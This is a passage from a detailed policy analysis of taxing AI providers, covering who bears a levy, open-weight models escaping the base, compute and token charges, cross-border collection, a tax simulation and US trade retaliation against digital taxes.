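Customers differ widely in how sensitive they are to price. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, describes overall demand as inelastic because businesses pay high prices for important work, while hobbyists and developers running automated jobs switch quickly to cheap models. Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models of similar measured ability but accounted for less than 30% of token use. A 3% price increase is unlikely to drive away customers who already pay ten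 times as much for a closed model.

Zhang and colleagues also found that customers leave mainly for better models. A leading model on OpenRouter loses half its share of revenue within 12 weeks, and about four fifths of the lost share goes to newer models from competing companies. Price competition accounts for almost none of the loss. Developers rarely change a closed model's price after release, so they would probably pass on a levy by charging more for the next model. Because customers switch to new models so quickly, most would pay the higher prices within months.

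All this evidence comes from businesses and developers who buy tokens. It leaves out chatbot subscribers and most large companies with negotiated contracts.

### Subscriptions and long contracts

To keep the same amount after a 3% levy, a provider would have to raise a $20 monthly subscription to $20.62, or by $7.42 a year. It might prefer to keep the price at $20 and give subscribers less. If an average subscriber costs $10 a month to serve, cutting their use by 6% saves 60 cents, the amount of the levy. A study of prices would then find no pass-through, even though subscribers bore the levy through worse service.

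The provider of a free chatbot could respond to a levy by showing more adverts or allowing fewer questions. If the levy covered only one source of income, the provider could rely more on others. Amazon could have done the same, because the taxes it faced applied to sellers' fees but not to shoppers' Prime memberships. Langenmayr and Muddasani found no sign that it did, since it raised Prime prices at the same time in all five countries, including Germany.

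Large companies often agree prices for a year or more. On a fixed-price contract worth $10 million a year, the provider would bear $300,000 a year until renewal, unless the contract let it add new taxes to the price. There was a similar delay in Spain, where Amazon didn't raise its fees until it issued its next price list, six months after the tax began. Langenmayr and Muddasani found no rise in book prices in France and Spain, where the law limits discounts on new books.

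A long delay before the levy starts, such as the year in Casar's bill, would let providers include it in more of their contracts, so customers would bear more of the cost from the first day. At renewal, a large bank can threaten to switch providers, while a small firm usually pays the list price.

### Start-ups and smaller providers

A threshold can exempt small companies from paying a levy directly, but they still buy from large ones. In the UK, 18 groups paid the digital services tax in its first year, and five of them paid about 90% of the total, according to Hebous and colleagues. Many small businesses sell through Amazon or advertise on Google, and the fees they paid went up even though they were far below the threshold.

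A contract-review app might charge lawyers $100, pay $20 of that for access to a model, and keep $5 as profit. If the provider passes on a 3% levy in full, access will cost $20.62 and the app's profit will fall to $4.38. If the app spent $60 on access, the increase would be $1.86, more than a third of its profit. The app could raise its own price, but only if its competitors faced the same increase.

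A company that builds an app on an AI model might compete with the model's provider. ITPro's *Amazon looks set to dodge UK Digital Services Tax* reported in 2020 that Amazon would gain a price advantage because the tax raised the cost of selling through its marketplace but didn't apply to goods it sold directly. A levy on model access could give an AI provider the same advantage if it didn't cover the provider's use of the model in its own apps. A levy on all AI revenue would remove that advantage, though the app company might then owe a levy on its own sales as well.

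Resellers with thin margins are especially exposed. OpenRouter adds a 5.5% fee when customers buy credits, so it receives $105.50 for $100 of credits. A 3% levy on the whole amount would be $3.17, more than half of the $5.50 fee. If the law counted only the fee as revenue, OpenRouter would owe 17 cents.

Small providers could gain from a threshold that exempts them from the levy. If a large competitor raises its price from $5 to $5.15 because of the levy, an exempt company can keep its price at $5 and win customers, or raise it to $5.10 and earn more per sale. For companies above the threshold, the levy itself matters more than the paperwork. Faivre and Cen argue that even small firms can often meet new tax obligations without hiring a compliance team, because they already file tax returns.

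### Investors and the country that charges the levy

Investors bear whatever the provider can't recover from its customers, suppliers or staff, plus any profit it loses on lower sales. Most of this cost falls on the people who own the shares when legislators announce the levy, because the share price should fall to reflect lower expected profits, and later buyers pay less. A start-up that still has to raise money bears the cost by giving investors a larger stake for the same amount. Some projects would no longer be worth funding.

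Hebous and Klemm (2026), in *Can Siri and Alexa Pay Taxes?*, argue that the burden of AI-specific taxes falls on people, and they favour taxing digital companies' exceptional profits. For a country that imports most of its AI, it also matters where those people live. The country gains $60 million from abroad if foreign shareholders bear the whole levy on the invented group, but if local customers bear it all through higher prices, they have paid for the journalism, research or oversight themselves.

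## Open-weight models and other ways out of the base

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. If its developer sells nothing connected with the model, a levy on the developer's AI revenue collects nothing. Developers of closed models earn money from token fees, subscriptions and charges for customising a model, according to *Economic Incentives of Open Source Foundation Models*. Once the weights are public, other companies can sell the same services.

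A fee on a group's worldwide revenue would still raise money. If the invented group released its model and lost all $20 billion of its AI revenue, a 5% fee on the remaining $80 billion would raise $4 billion. Amazon, which published the weights of its Ergo model in December 2026, would also still owe the fee, because it earns most of its revenue from shopping and cloud computing. A start-up that released an equally good model would owe almost nothing.

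### Who would owe what

Suppose people and companies in the levying country use a released model to process 40 trillion tokens a year, a quarter of them in each of four ways:

- A host sells access to the model for $1 per million tokens, which brings in $10 million.
- A bank runs the model on its own servers, for its own staff.
- Thousands of people run it on their laptops.
- A software company runs it inside an office suite, and the law counts $10 million of the suite's revenue as AI revenue.

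The host, the bank and the software company each spend $5 million on computing, and none of them sells AI abroad. The table shows what they would owe if the law covered everyone who sells or runs the model. The rates would raise $60 million from the invented group, and the compute charge leaves out training.

| Who | 0.3% of worldwide AI revenue | 3% of local AI revenue | 15 cents per million tokens | 6% of computing costs |
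|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer that released the model | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Host | $30,000 | $300,000 | $1.5 million | $300,000 |
| Bank | $0 | $0 | $1.5 million | $300,000 |
| Laptop users | $0 | $0 | $1.5 million in theory | Nobody measures it |
| Software company | $30,000 | $300,000 | $1.5 million | $300,000 |

If the law makes only the developer pay, it collects nothing under any of these bases, because the developer neither sells nor runs the model. Moving the duty to hosts would collect money from the host, but not from the bank or the laptop users, who don't buy from a host. A token charge could cover the bank in principle, but the bank would count its own tokens, with no customer to check the number.

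The software company's bill depends on how the law treats AI inside other products. Open Future's levy would cover the company's product only as "deemed" model access. If the company bought access from the host instead of running the model itself, the host would owe the levy on that sale.

Under Representative Casar's bill, the bank would owe tax if it used the model to cut its workforce costs. At $1 per million tokens, the bank's tokens are worth $10 million, so it would owe $200,000 at the starting rate of 2%. But a bank that reduced its workforce by not replacing retirees could argue that the model did not cause the reduction.

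Closed models can also fall outside the base. If a phone maker installs its own model on its phones and doesn't charge for it separately, there is no invoice for the model and no hosting company processes its tokens.

### How close open models are to closed ones

Companies have more reason to take these routes when open models are good. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) measures an open model's gap as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index of benchmarks. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind a Claude model. The gap was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out in November, and it will keep growing until someone releases a better open model. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind on 3 December.

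The gap varies with the task. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of the research group's findings, put it at six to seven months for cybersecurity. For January to May, Epoch AI found an average gap of four months across a broader set of abilities.

While closed models lead open-weight ones, a customer who needs the newest abilities has to buy access to a closed model, so a levy on closed models is fairly secure. The lead lasts for an important part of a model's commercial life, since customers move to newer models within months.

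The best open model is too large for a typical home computer. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). Even at half a byte per parameter, it would need 1.5 terabytes of memory. A bank can buy servers with that much memory, but a laptop with 64 gigabytes could hold only about 4% of the model. Laptop users have to choose much smaller models, though these improve quickly. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card trailed the best models by a year or less.

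### How much use has already moved

Open models' share of tokens has risen sharply on the two platforms that publish it, OpenRouter and Vercel, which run similar services. The table uses OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026), Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) and *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026). The 2025 baseline comes from research by Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue, which MIT Sloan describes.

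| Platform | Period | Open models' share of tokens | Open models' share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter | May to September 2025 | About 20% | About 4% |
| OpenRouter | First week of December 2025 | 31% | – |
| Vercel | April 2026 | 11% | – |
| Vercel | June 2026 | 29% | Under 4% |
| Vercel | August 2026 | 56% | – |
| OpenRouter | Late November 2026 | 78% | Just over 25% |

The cost of exempting open models therefore depends heavily on the base. Suppose the levying country's market looked like OpenRouter's in late November, and that either a revenue levy or a token charge would raise $30 million if it covered all models. Exempting open models would reduce the amount raised by about $8 million under the revenue levy and about $23 million under the token charge.

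The shares also imply that customers paid roughly ten times as much per token for closed models as for open ones, on Vercel in June and on OpenRouter in November. Most of that difference probably comes from which models they chose, because the price gap is much smaller for the strongest open models. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, gives Kimi's price as $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. That is half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 and the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the price of the best open model in September at 60% of the leading closed model's.

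OpenRouter is a poor guide to the whole market. It handled only about 1% of the world's spending on running models when Nagle and Yue studied it, and Nagle told MIT Sloan that it attracts people who want to swap between models. Lambert (2026), in *How big is the open model economy today?*, calls all the available measures "incredibly imprecise". But use elsewhere is also large. Lambert reports an announcement by Fireworks, a company that hosts open models, that it serves more than 40 trillion tokens a day on models customised for its customers, not counting its other models. OpenRouter's total in late November was about 36 trillion a day. None of these figures includes models that companies run on their own servers or people run on their laptops, so nobody knows how much use escapes the base in those ways.

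### When a charge makes customers switch

A charge of 50 cents per million tokens adds 10% to the price of a model that sells for $5 per million tokens and 50% to the price of a $1 model. Suppose each model has an exempt open-weight substitute that costs 20% more, including the trouble of switching.

| | $5 closed model | $1 closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the exempt substitute | $6.00 | $1.20 |
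| Closed model with a 50-cent charge | $5.50 | $1.50 |
| Closed model with a 10% surcharge | $5.50 | $1.10 |
| Closed model with a 3% levy, fully passed on | $5.15 | $1.03 |

The 50-cent charge makes customers of the $1 model switch, but not customers of the $5 model. If those who switch use 10 trillion tokens a year, they pay $2 million more than before, and the government gets none of the $5 million it expected from them. The 10% surcharge and the 3% levy don't make either group switch.

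Many customers pay far less than $1 per million tokens. In one week of November, the average price for automated agents' use of OpenRouter was 12 cents per million tokens, partly because text that agents reread is billed at a discount. A 50-cent charge would raise that price to about five times its current level.

In Nagle and Yue's data, most customers used closed models even though these cost six times as much on average as competing open ones, according to the Linux Foundation's *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era*. Open models have since gained most of OpenRouter's tokens without any levy, so a government could easily blame its levy for a shift that was already happening.

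### Whether to exempt open models

Paul Keller argues in his Bot Populi essay that a levy on every use of AI would obstruct academic research, civil-society projects and open models, which let people adopt AI without depending on commercial providers. He also wants part of the proceeds to pay for public AI, which would build on the same research. Charging open development would therefore take money from work that the levy is meant to support.

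Keller's levy would apply only when someone sells a service, so publishing a model's weights would not trigger it, but selling access to the hosted model would. Mark Cuban's exemption is broader. It covers open-source models and personal devices, and Digital Today reports that he wants to avoid holding back innovation. Read literally, it would let a large cloud company sell access to an open model such as Kimi without paying, while a small developer selling its own closed model would pay up to 50 cents per million tokens.

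Exempting personal devices is easier to defend. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model on the handset, even without a signal. A government would have to monitor the phone to levy that use, and would collect almost nothing.

The main arguments against exempting hosted open models are that it would reduce revenue and give their sellers an advantage. If the levy pays for oversight, the exemption would also leave out models that need overseeing. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users received the updates.

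Legislators would also have to define "open". Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none supplied the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires. An exemption based on that definition might therefore cover none of them. An exemption for any model with downloadable weights could cover a model whose licence lets only its developer sell access.

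The looser rule could produce odd results. Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and published the weights on 4 November. Its sales would have been subject to the levy for 12 days and then exempt, although customers were buying access to the same model.

### Charging hosts or hardware

Exempting the release of open models but charging commercial hosting would treat sellers of open and closed models alike. In the switching example, the open substitute would cost $1.70 with a 50-cent charge, so customers would stay with the closed model at $1.50. A large customer might still leave if it could run an open model itself for $1.30. With a 3% levy, leaving would save it money only if it could run the model for less than $1.03.

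A revenue threshold, which Irwin and colleagues favour for their token tax, would exempt small hosts. It could also exempt much of the market, because sales may be split among many hosts, and OpenRouter alone now lists 131. If twenty hosts each sold $20 million of access in the country, a $25 million threshold would exempt all $400 million. Exempting only the first $5 million of each host's revenue instead would leave $300 million in the base, and a 3% levy would raise $9 million.

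A charge on hardware applies to companies that run models themselves, whichever model they use. One option Ramzanali lists is a tax on computer equipment, which data-centre operators would pay. At the prices used for the invented group, the bank needs 250 chips costing $10 million. A 15% charge on chip purchases would cost it $1.5 million every five years, or $300,000 a year.

Representative Salinas expects her electricity charge to raise $1.76 billion a year, according to Leddy, but the bank might not owe any of it. The bank's chips draw 375 kilowatts, well below the bill's 1-megawatt threshold. A company could run about 660 such chips at one site without owing the charge.

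Hardware charges also fall on universities that run open models for research, unless the law gives them a refund. A host could pay twice, once on its chips and once on its sales. Irwin and colleagues are open to combining a token tax with a compute tax. A credit could prevent the double charge. If the host subtracted its $300,000 hardware charge from its $300,000 revenue levy, it would owe nothing more, while the bank, which has no sales, would still have paid $300,000.

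No hardware charge can precisely target people who run models on their laptops. A government could add a small charge to the price of every laptop, much as European countries do for copying equipment, but most buyers might never run a model.

### Finding models that companies run themselves

Irwin and colleagues regard self-hosting as a central problem for their token tax, because a company can run an open model on its own machines with no cloud company to report it. They suggest research into an international registry of advanced AI chips, so that governments would know who can run large models. They also suggest hardware attestation, in which a protected part of a chip produces a signed record of what the chip has done.

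A registry would show that the bank owned 250 chips, but the bank might use them to model financial risk. An attested record could show that the chips spent 2 million chip-hours a year running AI models. That would be enough to charge the bank 15 cents per chip-hour, or $300,000 a year. A token tax would also need a record of how many tokens the chips processed, so these methods suit a compute charge better than the token tax that Irwin and colleagues propose. Neither method would help much with older chips or consumer graphics cards.

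The records could also be intrusive. Hospitals and law firms may run their own models to keep their data from outsiders. A chip could report only totals, but Irwin and colleagues list confidentiality among the unsolved research questions. Wossnig recounts that Palmer Luckey objected to Cuban's plan partly because it would create a way to monitor people's use of AI.

Irwin and colleagues accept that their system would be expensive to run, but expect it to cost little compared with the tax revenue that governments could lose to automation. That comparison is too generous to a chip registry, whose cost should be weighed against the extra revenue it collects. A 6% compute charge on companies running models on the bank's scale would raise $300 million a year if there were 1,000 of them, but only $6 million if there were twenty.

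A government could begin more cheaply by asking companies on their tax returns how much computing they use to run AI models. Auditors could compare the answers with chip purchases and electricity bills. Some companies would lie, but the returns would give officials a first estimate of how much self-hosting there is before they decided whether to build a registry.

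## Collecting across borders

A levy on AI services sold across borders can be based on the location of the company, the servers or the customer. Suppose a British firm pays $100 for access to a model that an American company runs on servers in Ireland, and each country's levy is 3%.

| Rule | Country that charges | Levy | How the provider could escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the company is based | United States | $3 | Move its headquarters |
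| Where the servers are | Ireland | $3 | Serve British customers from elsewhere |
| Where the customer is | United Kingdom | $3 | Stop selling in Britain |

If each government picks the rule that favours it, the provider owes $9. But the provider owes nothing if the United States charges only for servers on its own soil, Ireland charges only for Irish customers, and Britain charges only British companies.

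It can be unclear where a company is based. Wossnig notes that OpenAI's British and European customers sign contracts with its Irish company or its American parent. If the law uses the seller's location, an American provider could count as Irish, so a rule based on the company's location has to use the parent's.

Like a compute charge, a rule based on server location would give most countries very little revenue. Irwin and colleagues distinguish the "Compute North", the few rich countries with advanced AI chips, from the "Compute South", which has to rent computing from them. Irwin and colleagues would charge their token tax in the customer's country, partly so that the Compute South gets revenue too.

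### Countries that sell AI and countries that buy it

A levy on domestic providers alone can drive customers to foreign ones, as Dave Friedman and Palmer Luckey warned about Mark Cuban's token charge. If the United States charged American providers 3% on all their sales, a Chinese competitor could undercut them, even when selling to Americans. A levy on sales to American customers would apply to both American and foreign providers and would exempt American exports.

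A levy on domestic sales alone would also raise less. Suppose the invented group is American and earns $8 billion of its $20 billion of AI revenue at home. A 3% levy would raise $600 million on all the group's sales, but $240 million on its domestic sales. Foreign providers' sales in the United States would make up some of the difference, but probably not much while American companies lead the market.

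A country that imports most of its AI has few domestic providers to protect. But the revenue it wants to levy goes abroad, and the foreign providers' home government may retaliate.

### Wossnig's simulation

Leonard Wossnig, a computer scientist at University College London, built a simulation in June 2026 to compare taxes in a heavily automated economy. It follows 2,000 households over 600 periods, along with firms, a government and the rest of the world. Every payment is someone else's income, so money can't appear or vanish.

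Wossnig's model divides production into routine work, done by workers and robots, and "cognitive" work, done by higher-skilled workers and AI. The pace of automation is set in advance, and machines eventually do about 95% of routine tasks and 99% of cognitive tasks.

Wossnig separates robots from AI because their owners earn money differently. Companies can build more robots and data centres, so competition keeps the return on them low. The owner of a leading model can charge well above cost, and Wossnig sets this excess, or rent, at a quarter of the value that cognitive work adds, which is about 13% of the country's output. When the owner is foreign, local firms pay the rent as a licence fee and deduct it from their taxable profits, so it is not taxed as corporate income.

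The table shows the results once the economy has settled down. A withholding tax is one that the payer deducts before sending money abroad.

| Policy | Revenue, share of output | Government's net worth, multiple of output | Foreign share of the country's capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tax on AI or robots | 0.0% | 0.9 | 69% |
| No tax, and 80% of AI computing abroad | 0.0% | 0.9 | 69% |
| 15% tax on income from robots | 1.5% | 1.5 | 64% |
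| 10% levy on AI revenue | 3.7% | 2.8 | 51% |
| 30% withholding tax on the licence fee, paid out to residents | 4.0% | 0.9 | 40% |
| Robot tax and AI levy together | 5.2% | 3.2 | 48% |

The withholding tax takes 30% of the licence fee and raises about 4% of output. But tax treaties usually cap such taxes well below 30%, and at 10% it would raise only about 1.3% of output.

The AI levy applies to the ordinary income that AI earns as well as to the rent, although Wossnig calls it "the effective instrument on the rent". At a rate of 10%, it raises about 1.3% of output from the rent and 2.4% from the rest of its base. A 3% levy on the same base would raise about 1.1% of output. The simulation therefore shows that a levy on AI revenue can raise a lot of money, but not that it falls mainly on excess profits.

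The ownership figures depend on the strong assumption that the foreign owner can spend its income only on assets in the country, so it steadily buys up local companies. When Wossnig instead lets the owner take all its income abroad as goods, its share of the country's capital falls to zero. Output also falls by more than a quarter, because the owner no longer invests the money locally.

### How the owner responds

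Moving servers abroad doesn't help the owner avoid the levy. The levy still raises 3.7% of output when only a fifth of the computing is done at home. Wossnig acknowledges that this follows from his definition of the base, which covers AI value recognised in the country wherever the servers are.

If the owner can book part of the licence fee in a low-tax country, revenue from a combination of taxes falls from 7.6% of output to 5.3%. Wossnig therefore recommends strict rules on where companies record their income. A levy on what customers pay would be less exposed to this problem, because the customer's invoice shows the price whichever subsidiary sends it.

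The owner might also supply less AI to a country that taxes it. In that version of the simulation, a levy and a withholding tax together reduce output to about 78% of its untaxed level. Wossnig concludes that the levy is costly but not self-defeating, because simulated revenue keeps growing as the rate rises to 40%.

That conclusion is too favourable to the levy. If output would have been $100 billion, the country loses $22 billion of output to collect about $6 billion, assuming the two taxes together still take 7.6%. Some of the lost output would have gone to the foreign owner anyway. Wossnig also warns that his model magnifies lasting losses, so he caps them, and the true loss could be much smaller. But we can't conclude from the simulation that the revenue justifies the lost output.

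Wossnig also runs a version in which the AI's owner lives in the country, as in the United States. The rent then stays there but makes wealth less equal. The Gini index, which runs from 0 when everyone has the same wealth to 1 when one household has it all, is 0.60 instead of 0.54. The country can reach this owner with a wealth tax, which it can't do when the owner is foreign.

The biggest uncertainty is whether the rent will exist. Most leading developers have yet to earn lasting profits, and good open-weight models could force prices down. In the simulation, strong enough competition removes both the foreign owner's gains and the revenue from taxing them. Wossnig considers a rent of 13% of output cautious, and in other runs it grows to a quarter of output or nearly half.

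He hasn't matched the AI results to actual profits or investment, and the model contains no tokens and no separate tax on computing costs. His abstract's claim that compute and token taxes largely miss the rent is therefore based on argument rather than simulation. He advises readers to "treat the structural orderings as reliable and the magnitudes as illustrative".

### Tariffs and digital services taxes

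Wossnig leaves trade retaliation out of the model but calls it the "binding constraint in practice". Digital services taxes are the best guide to how the United States might respond to foreign AI levies, since they are also based on where the customer is and fall mostly on American companies.

From 2019 to 2021, the United States investigated digital services taxes under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs against countries whose policies unfairly burden American commerce. Wossnig lists France, Austria, Italy, Spain, Turkey and the United Kingdom among the targets. The United States decided on 25% tariffs but suspended them during international tax talks, and they never took effect.

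Those tariffs were meant to be roughly proportional to the taxes. A 3% levy raises $60 million a year from the invented group, and a 25% tariff would have to cover $240 million of goods a year to collect the same amount.

US pressure on countries with digital services taxes resumed in 2025. A presidential memorandum called for new investigations. Congress considered a retaliatory tax, known as Section 899, on companies and investors from those countries, but dropped it in June. By then, India had abolished its own digital tax, the equalisation levy.

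Canada withdrew its 3% tax on Canadian digital revenue on 29 June 2025, one day before the first payments were due on revenue going back to 2022. President Trump had broken off trade talks over the tax two days before Canada withdrew it. The withdrawal restarted the talks, but a month later the United States raised its tariff on many Canadian goods from 25% to 35%, citing other disputes.

Trump's threats in 2026 have been far out of proportion to the taxes. In April he said he might "impose a big tariff on the UK" (Lacey 2026, *The UK tax that makes President Trump furious*, written for the campaign group Tax Justice UK). Britain's tax raises about £800 million a year, and it sells the United States about £60 billion of goods a year. Even a 2% tariff on those goods would raise £1.2 billion if trade stayed the same, although American buyers would bear part of it.

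In June, Trump told France to drop its digital tax or face a 100% tariff on French wine and champagne, according to 鉅亨網's *#數位稅 新聞*, a Taiwanese news digest. Later that month, he threatened a 100% tariff on imports from EU countries planning new digital services taxes, according to Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*.

In July, Trump announced a Section 301 investigation of the EU. CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices* (2026) links the investigation to fines on American technology companies, not to taxes, but the same law could support tariffs over an AI levy. *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税，为何又是“301调查”？* (冯, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, quotes a trade consultant who points out that such tariffs may hit exporters with no connection to technology. A levy on American AI providers could therefore lead to tariffs on wine,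 for example.

The United States uses the law readily. In November 2026, the US Trade Representative made findings under it against 14 economies over excess manufacturing capacity (USTR, 2026).

Wossnig's claim that American pressure on digital taxes "has largely worked" was fair for Canada and India, but France, Italy, Spain, Austria and Britain were still charging theirs in December 2026. France's National Assembly voted in October 2025 to double the country's rate to 6%, although it has stayed at 3%.

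### Whether the taxes discriminate

The United States objects that governments choose the services and revenue thresholds for digital services taxes so that the taxes fall on American companies and spare local ones. It also objects to taxing revenue instead of profit. Wham (2026), writing for the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), an American trade group, calls the taxes "discriminatory" in *CCIA Releases Report on Cost, Status of Key Digital Services Taxes*.

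The European Commission answered Trump's June threat by saying that the EU and its members have a sovereign right to set their own taxes, and that digital taxes treat all companies alike. According to 鉅亨網, it promised a swift response to any unjustified measure but said it still preferred a global solution.

Both sides describe the taxes accurately. The laws don't mention nationality, but few European companies are large enough to owe much. An AI levy would have the same problem, because most of the largest providers are American.

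Legislators could weaken the complaint by charging smaller local companies too. Suppose ten of them earn $20 million each from AI, and a law exempts any company with less than $25 million of local revenue. At 3%, the exemption saves them a total of $6 million and leaves mostly foreign providers paying. Removing it would impose paperwork on small firms and raise little revenue, but might be worth it to avoid a tariff. Mistral's offer to pay a European levy also helps, since it would be hard to argue that the levy spares Europe's best-known developer.

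### International talks

The most ambitious plan for sharing taxes on large companies among countries has stalled. In 2021 more than 130 countries working through the OECD backed Pillar One, which would let countries tax part of a multinational's profit according to where its customers are. It would apply to groups with more than €20 billion of revenue and a profit margin above 10%, and countries would share the right to tax a quarter of the profit above that margin.

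Suppose the hypothetical group makes a profit of $20 billion on its $100 billion of revenue. The first $10 billion stays outside the plan, and countries share a quarter of the rest, or $2.5 billion. A country with 6% of the group's sales could tax $150 million of that profit, raising $37.5 million at a 25% rate. The country would get nothing from an AI specialist that made a loss.

Pillar One can't realistically take effect without the United States, where many of the affected groups are based, and Trump rejected the OECD deal in January 2025. The draft treaty would require countries to give up digital services taxes and similar measures. An AI levy based on customers' location could fall under that ban if nearly all the payers were foreign. Law360's *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy* reports that the participating countries asked the OECD in October 2026 for a plan to continue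 the work, so they have not yet agreed on a replacement.

Countries are also negotiating a tax convention at the United Nations. One of its first two protocols will cover income from services supplied across borders, which could include AI. The United States left the talks in February 2025. The negotiators are due to finish in 2027. The UN can adopt a text without American support, but the text would bind only the countries that ratify it.

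The World Trade Organization's rules concern customs duties. In 1998 its members agreed not to charge duties on electronic transmissions, and they kept renewing this moratorium. In 2024 they set it to expire by the end of March 2026, the month of their ministerial meeting in Cameroon, unless they renewed it again.

The moratorium on customs duties doesn't prohibit a levy on all AI sales to local customers, because such a levy is an internal tax. A customs duty on AI would apply only to foreign providers' output as it entered the country. Governments would still have to keep any promises they had made to treat foreign services no less favorably than domestic ones.

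The EU has come closest to a new levy. On 21 November 2026, European Council President António Costa proposed a 3% digital services levy as part of a plan for the EU's 2028–2034 budget. Euronews' *EU budget* (2026) reports that it would replace a disputed corporate tax in the plan. According to EconoTimes' *EU Budget Talks Revive Proposed 3% Digital Levy for 2028-2034* (2026), the levy would apply to companies with at least €50 million of digital revenue in the EU and more than €750 million worldwide.

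Peters's *Digital Services Tax* (2026) set out the CCIA's call for leaders to reject the levy at their summit the next day. After the summit, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said the levy had "broad support", although The Brussels Times' *EU budget talks eye digital tax amid Ukraine aid and tough cuts* (2026) also describes sharp divisions over it. On 4 December, Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, dismissed the cost as small change for technology giants and urged leaders not to give in to American pressure.

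Negotiators hope to discuss an EU directive in 2027 that would place a levy on digital services such as online advertising. EU tax laws need the agreement of all 27 members, so a single government could block it. To work as an AI levy, the directive would have to cover chatbot subscriptions and sales of tokens.

### Three ways to coordinate

Countries could adopt a common base and set their own rates. EU countries do this with VAT, subject to a minimum standard rate of 15%. Governments would have to agree on what counts as AI revenue, how to locate a customer and what information to exchange, but not on how to divide the money.

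This approach suits a levy on local revenue. Suppose three countries account for $2 billion, $1 billion and $500 million of the hypothetical group's AI sales, and have levy rates of 3%, 2% and 0%. They collect $60 million, $20 million and nothing, and no two countries charge the same sale. The country with no levy can't draw revenue away from the other two, because the customers in those countries stay where they are.

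A common base works less well for a levy on compute, because a country with a low rate could attract its neighbours' data centres. Governments would need to agree on a minimum rate, and the countries with the most data centres would have to join the agreement. For a fixed charge per token, governments would also have to agree on how to count tokens.

Alternatively, countries could jointly charge one levy and share the proceeds by formula. This is the only form of coordination that suits a levy on worldwide AI revenue, because providers would pay on that revenue once instead of once in every country. Governments would have to agree on the rate, the formula and who collects the money.

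The formula would be the hardest part. A 3% levy on the invented group's $20 billion of worldwide AI revenue raises $600 million. Suppose countries divide half of that by sales and half by population. A country with 10% of sales and 2% of the population gets 6%, or $36 million, when it could have raised $60 million by charging 3% on its own sales. A country with 3% of sales and 18% of the population gets $63 million instead of $18 million. Rich countries with large AI markets would have to give up revenue, and they have little reason to do so unless they want the levy to pay for something that all countries share.

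A smaller coalition could begin without waiting for other countries. Its members would need a common base, similar rates and a plan for responding if the United States retaliated against one of them. Canada faced that pressure alone. EU members can respond jointly under a 2023 law against economic coercion, which lets the EU impose trade restrictions when an outside country pressures any of them. A coalition that included countries outside the EU would have to negotiate a similar arrangement.

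Revenue from local customers is the best base for a coalition, because members can collect the levy without help from the providers' home countries. A levy on worldwide revenue would also tax sales in countries that hadn't joined, which could lead to disputes with their governments.

Members could also promise to end their levies once a wider agreement took effect. Britain, France, Italy, Spain and Austria made a similar promise about their digital services taxes in 2021, and in return the United States dropped its planned tariffs. The agreement they were waiting for, Pillar One, has stalled and they have kept their taxes, so the United States may want a fixed end date next time.

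Even willing countries can fail to agree on a base. In 2013 eleven EU members got permission to introduce a tax on financial transactions without the others, but they never settled which transactions to tax.

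## Matching the base to what the money pays for

Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves as much for everyone else and its supplier can't easily exclude people who don't pay. A free encyclopedia and a published method for testing whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon are both close to public goods. Markets supply too little of both. Suppose such a test costs $30 million to develop and would save each of ten AI developers $5 million. Together they would gain $50 million, but none would gain enough to justify paying for the test alone, and each would rather wait for the others to pay. A compulsory charge of $3 million each would fund the test and leave every developer $2 million better off.

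This argument justifies making somebody pay, but it doesn't show that AI providers should. Governments pay for basic science from general taxes, for example. A levy on AI providers needs a further reason for charging them in particular, and the choice of base depends on that reason.

The argument also fits some purposes better than others. A newspaper with a paywall can exclude readers and AI developers who don't pay, but an open encyclopedia or a public archive would undermine its purpose by doing the same.

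### Three conditions for funding the commons

In his Bot Populi essay, Keller sets three conditions for a levy on AI services, which he describes as political tests rather than technical ones:

- **The money must reach beyond copyright owners.** Developers trained their models on public-domain books, open-access research, library collections and everyday writing by people who never expected payment. Collecting societies mainly pay professionals. Keller would instead fund institutions that serve everyone, such as libraries, open-access publishers, public broadcasters and Wikipedia. He faults India's plan for paying only registered rightsholders, and he asks how much of the money should go to international cultural projects instead of staying in the country that collects it.
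- **Part of it must build public AI.** Otherwise the levy would support the sources of knowledge while a few companies controlled how people reach them. Keller accepts that a levy couldn't cover the whole cost. He hasn't settled on an institution to run public AI, but imagines something between Wikipedia's international organisation and a public broadcaster.
- **Open research must stay free of the charge.** A levy that starts when a company sells a service meets this condition automatically.

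Only the condition on research rules out any base. It excludes charges on training or chips, because universities would have to pay them too. The condition on copyright makes a simple revenue base easier to defend, because if the money goes to institutions, nobody has to work out which books or articles a model learned from.

Rightsholders start from a different principle, that a company owes payment to the owner of each work it uses. British publishers relied on it when they rejected Mistral's levy. On this view, money that developers owe novelists shouldn't pay for a library's servers. This principle supports licences but gives no reason to prefer one levy base over another.

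The two sides are partly answering different questions. Rightsholders want to settle what AI companies owe particular people, while Keller wants to maintain public knowledge. A government could require both licences and a levy, but developers would then pay twice for protected works on the open web.

### The case for a licence set by law

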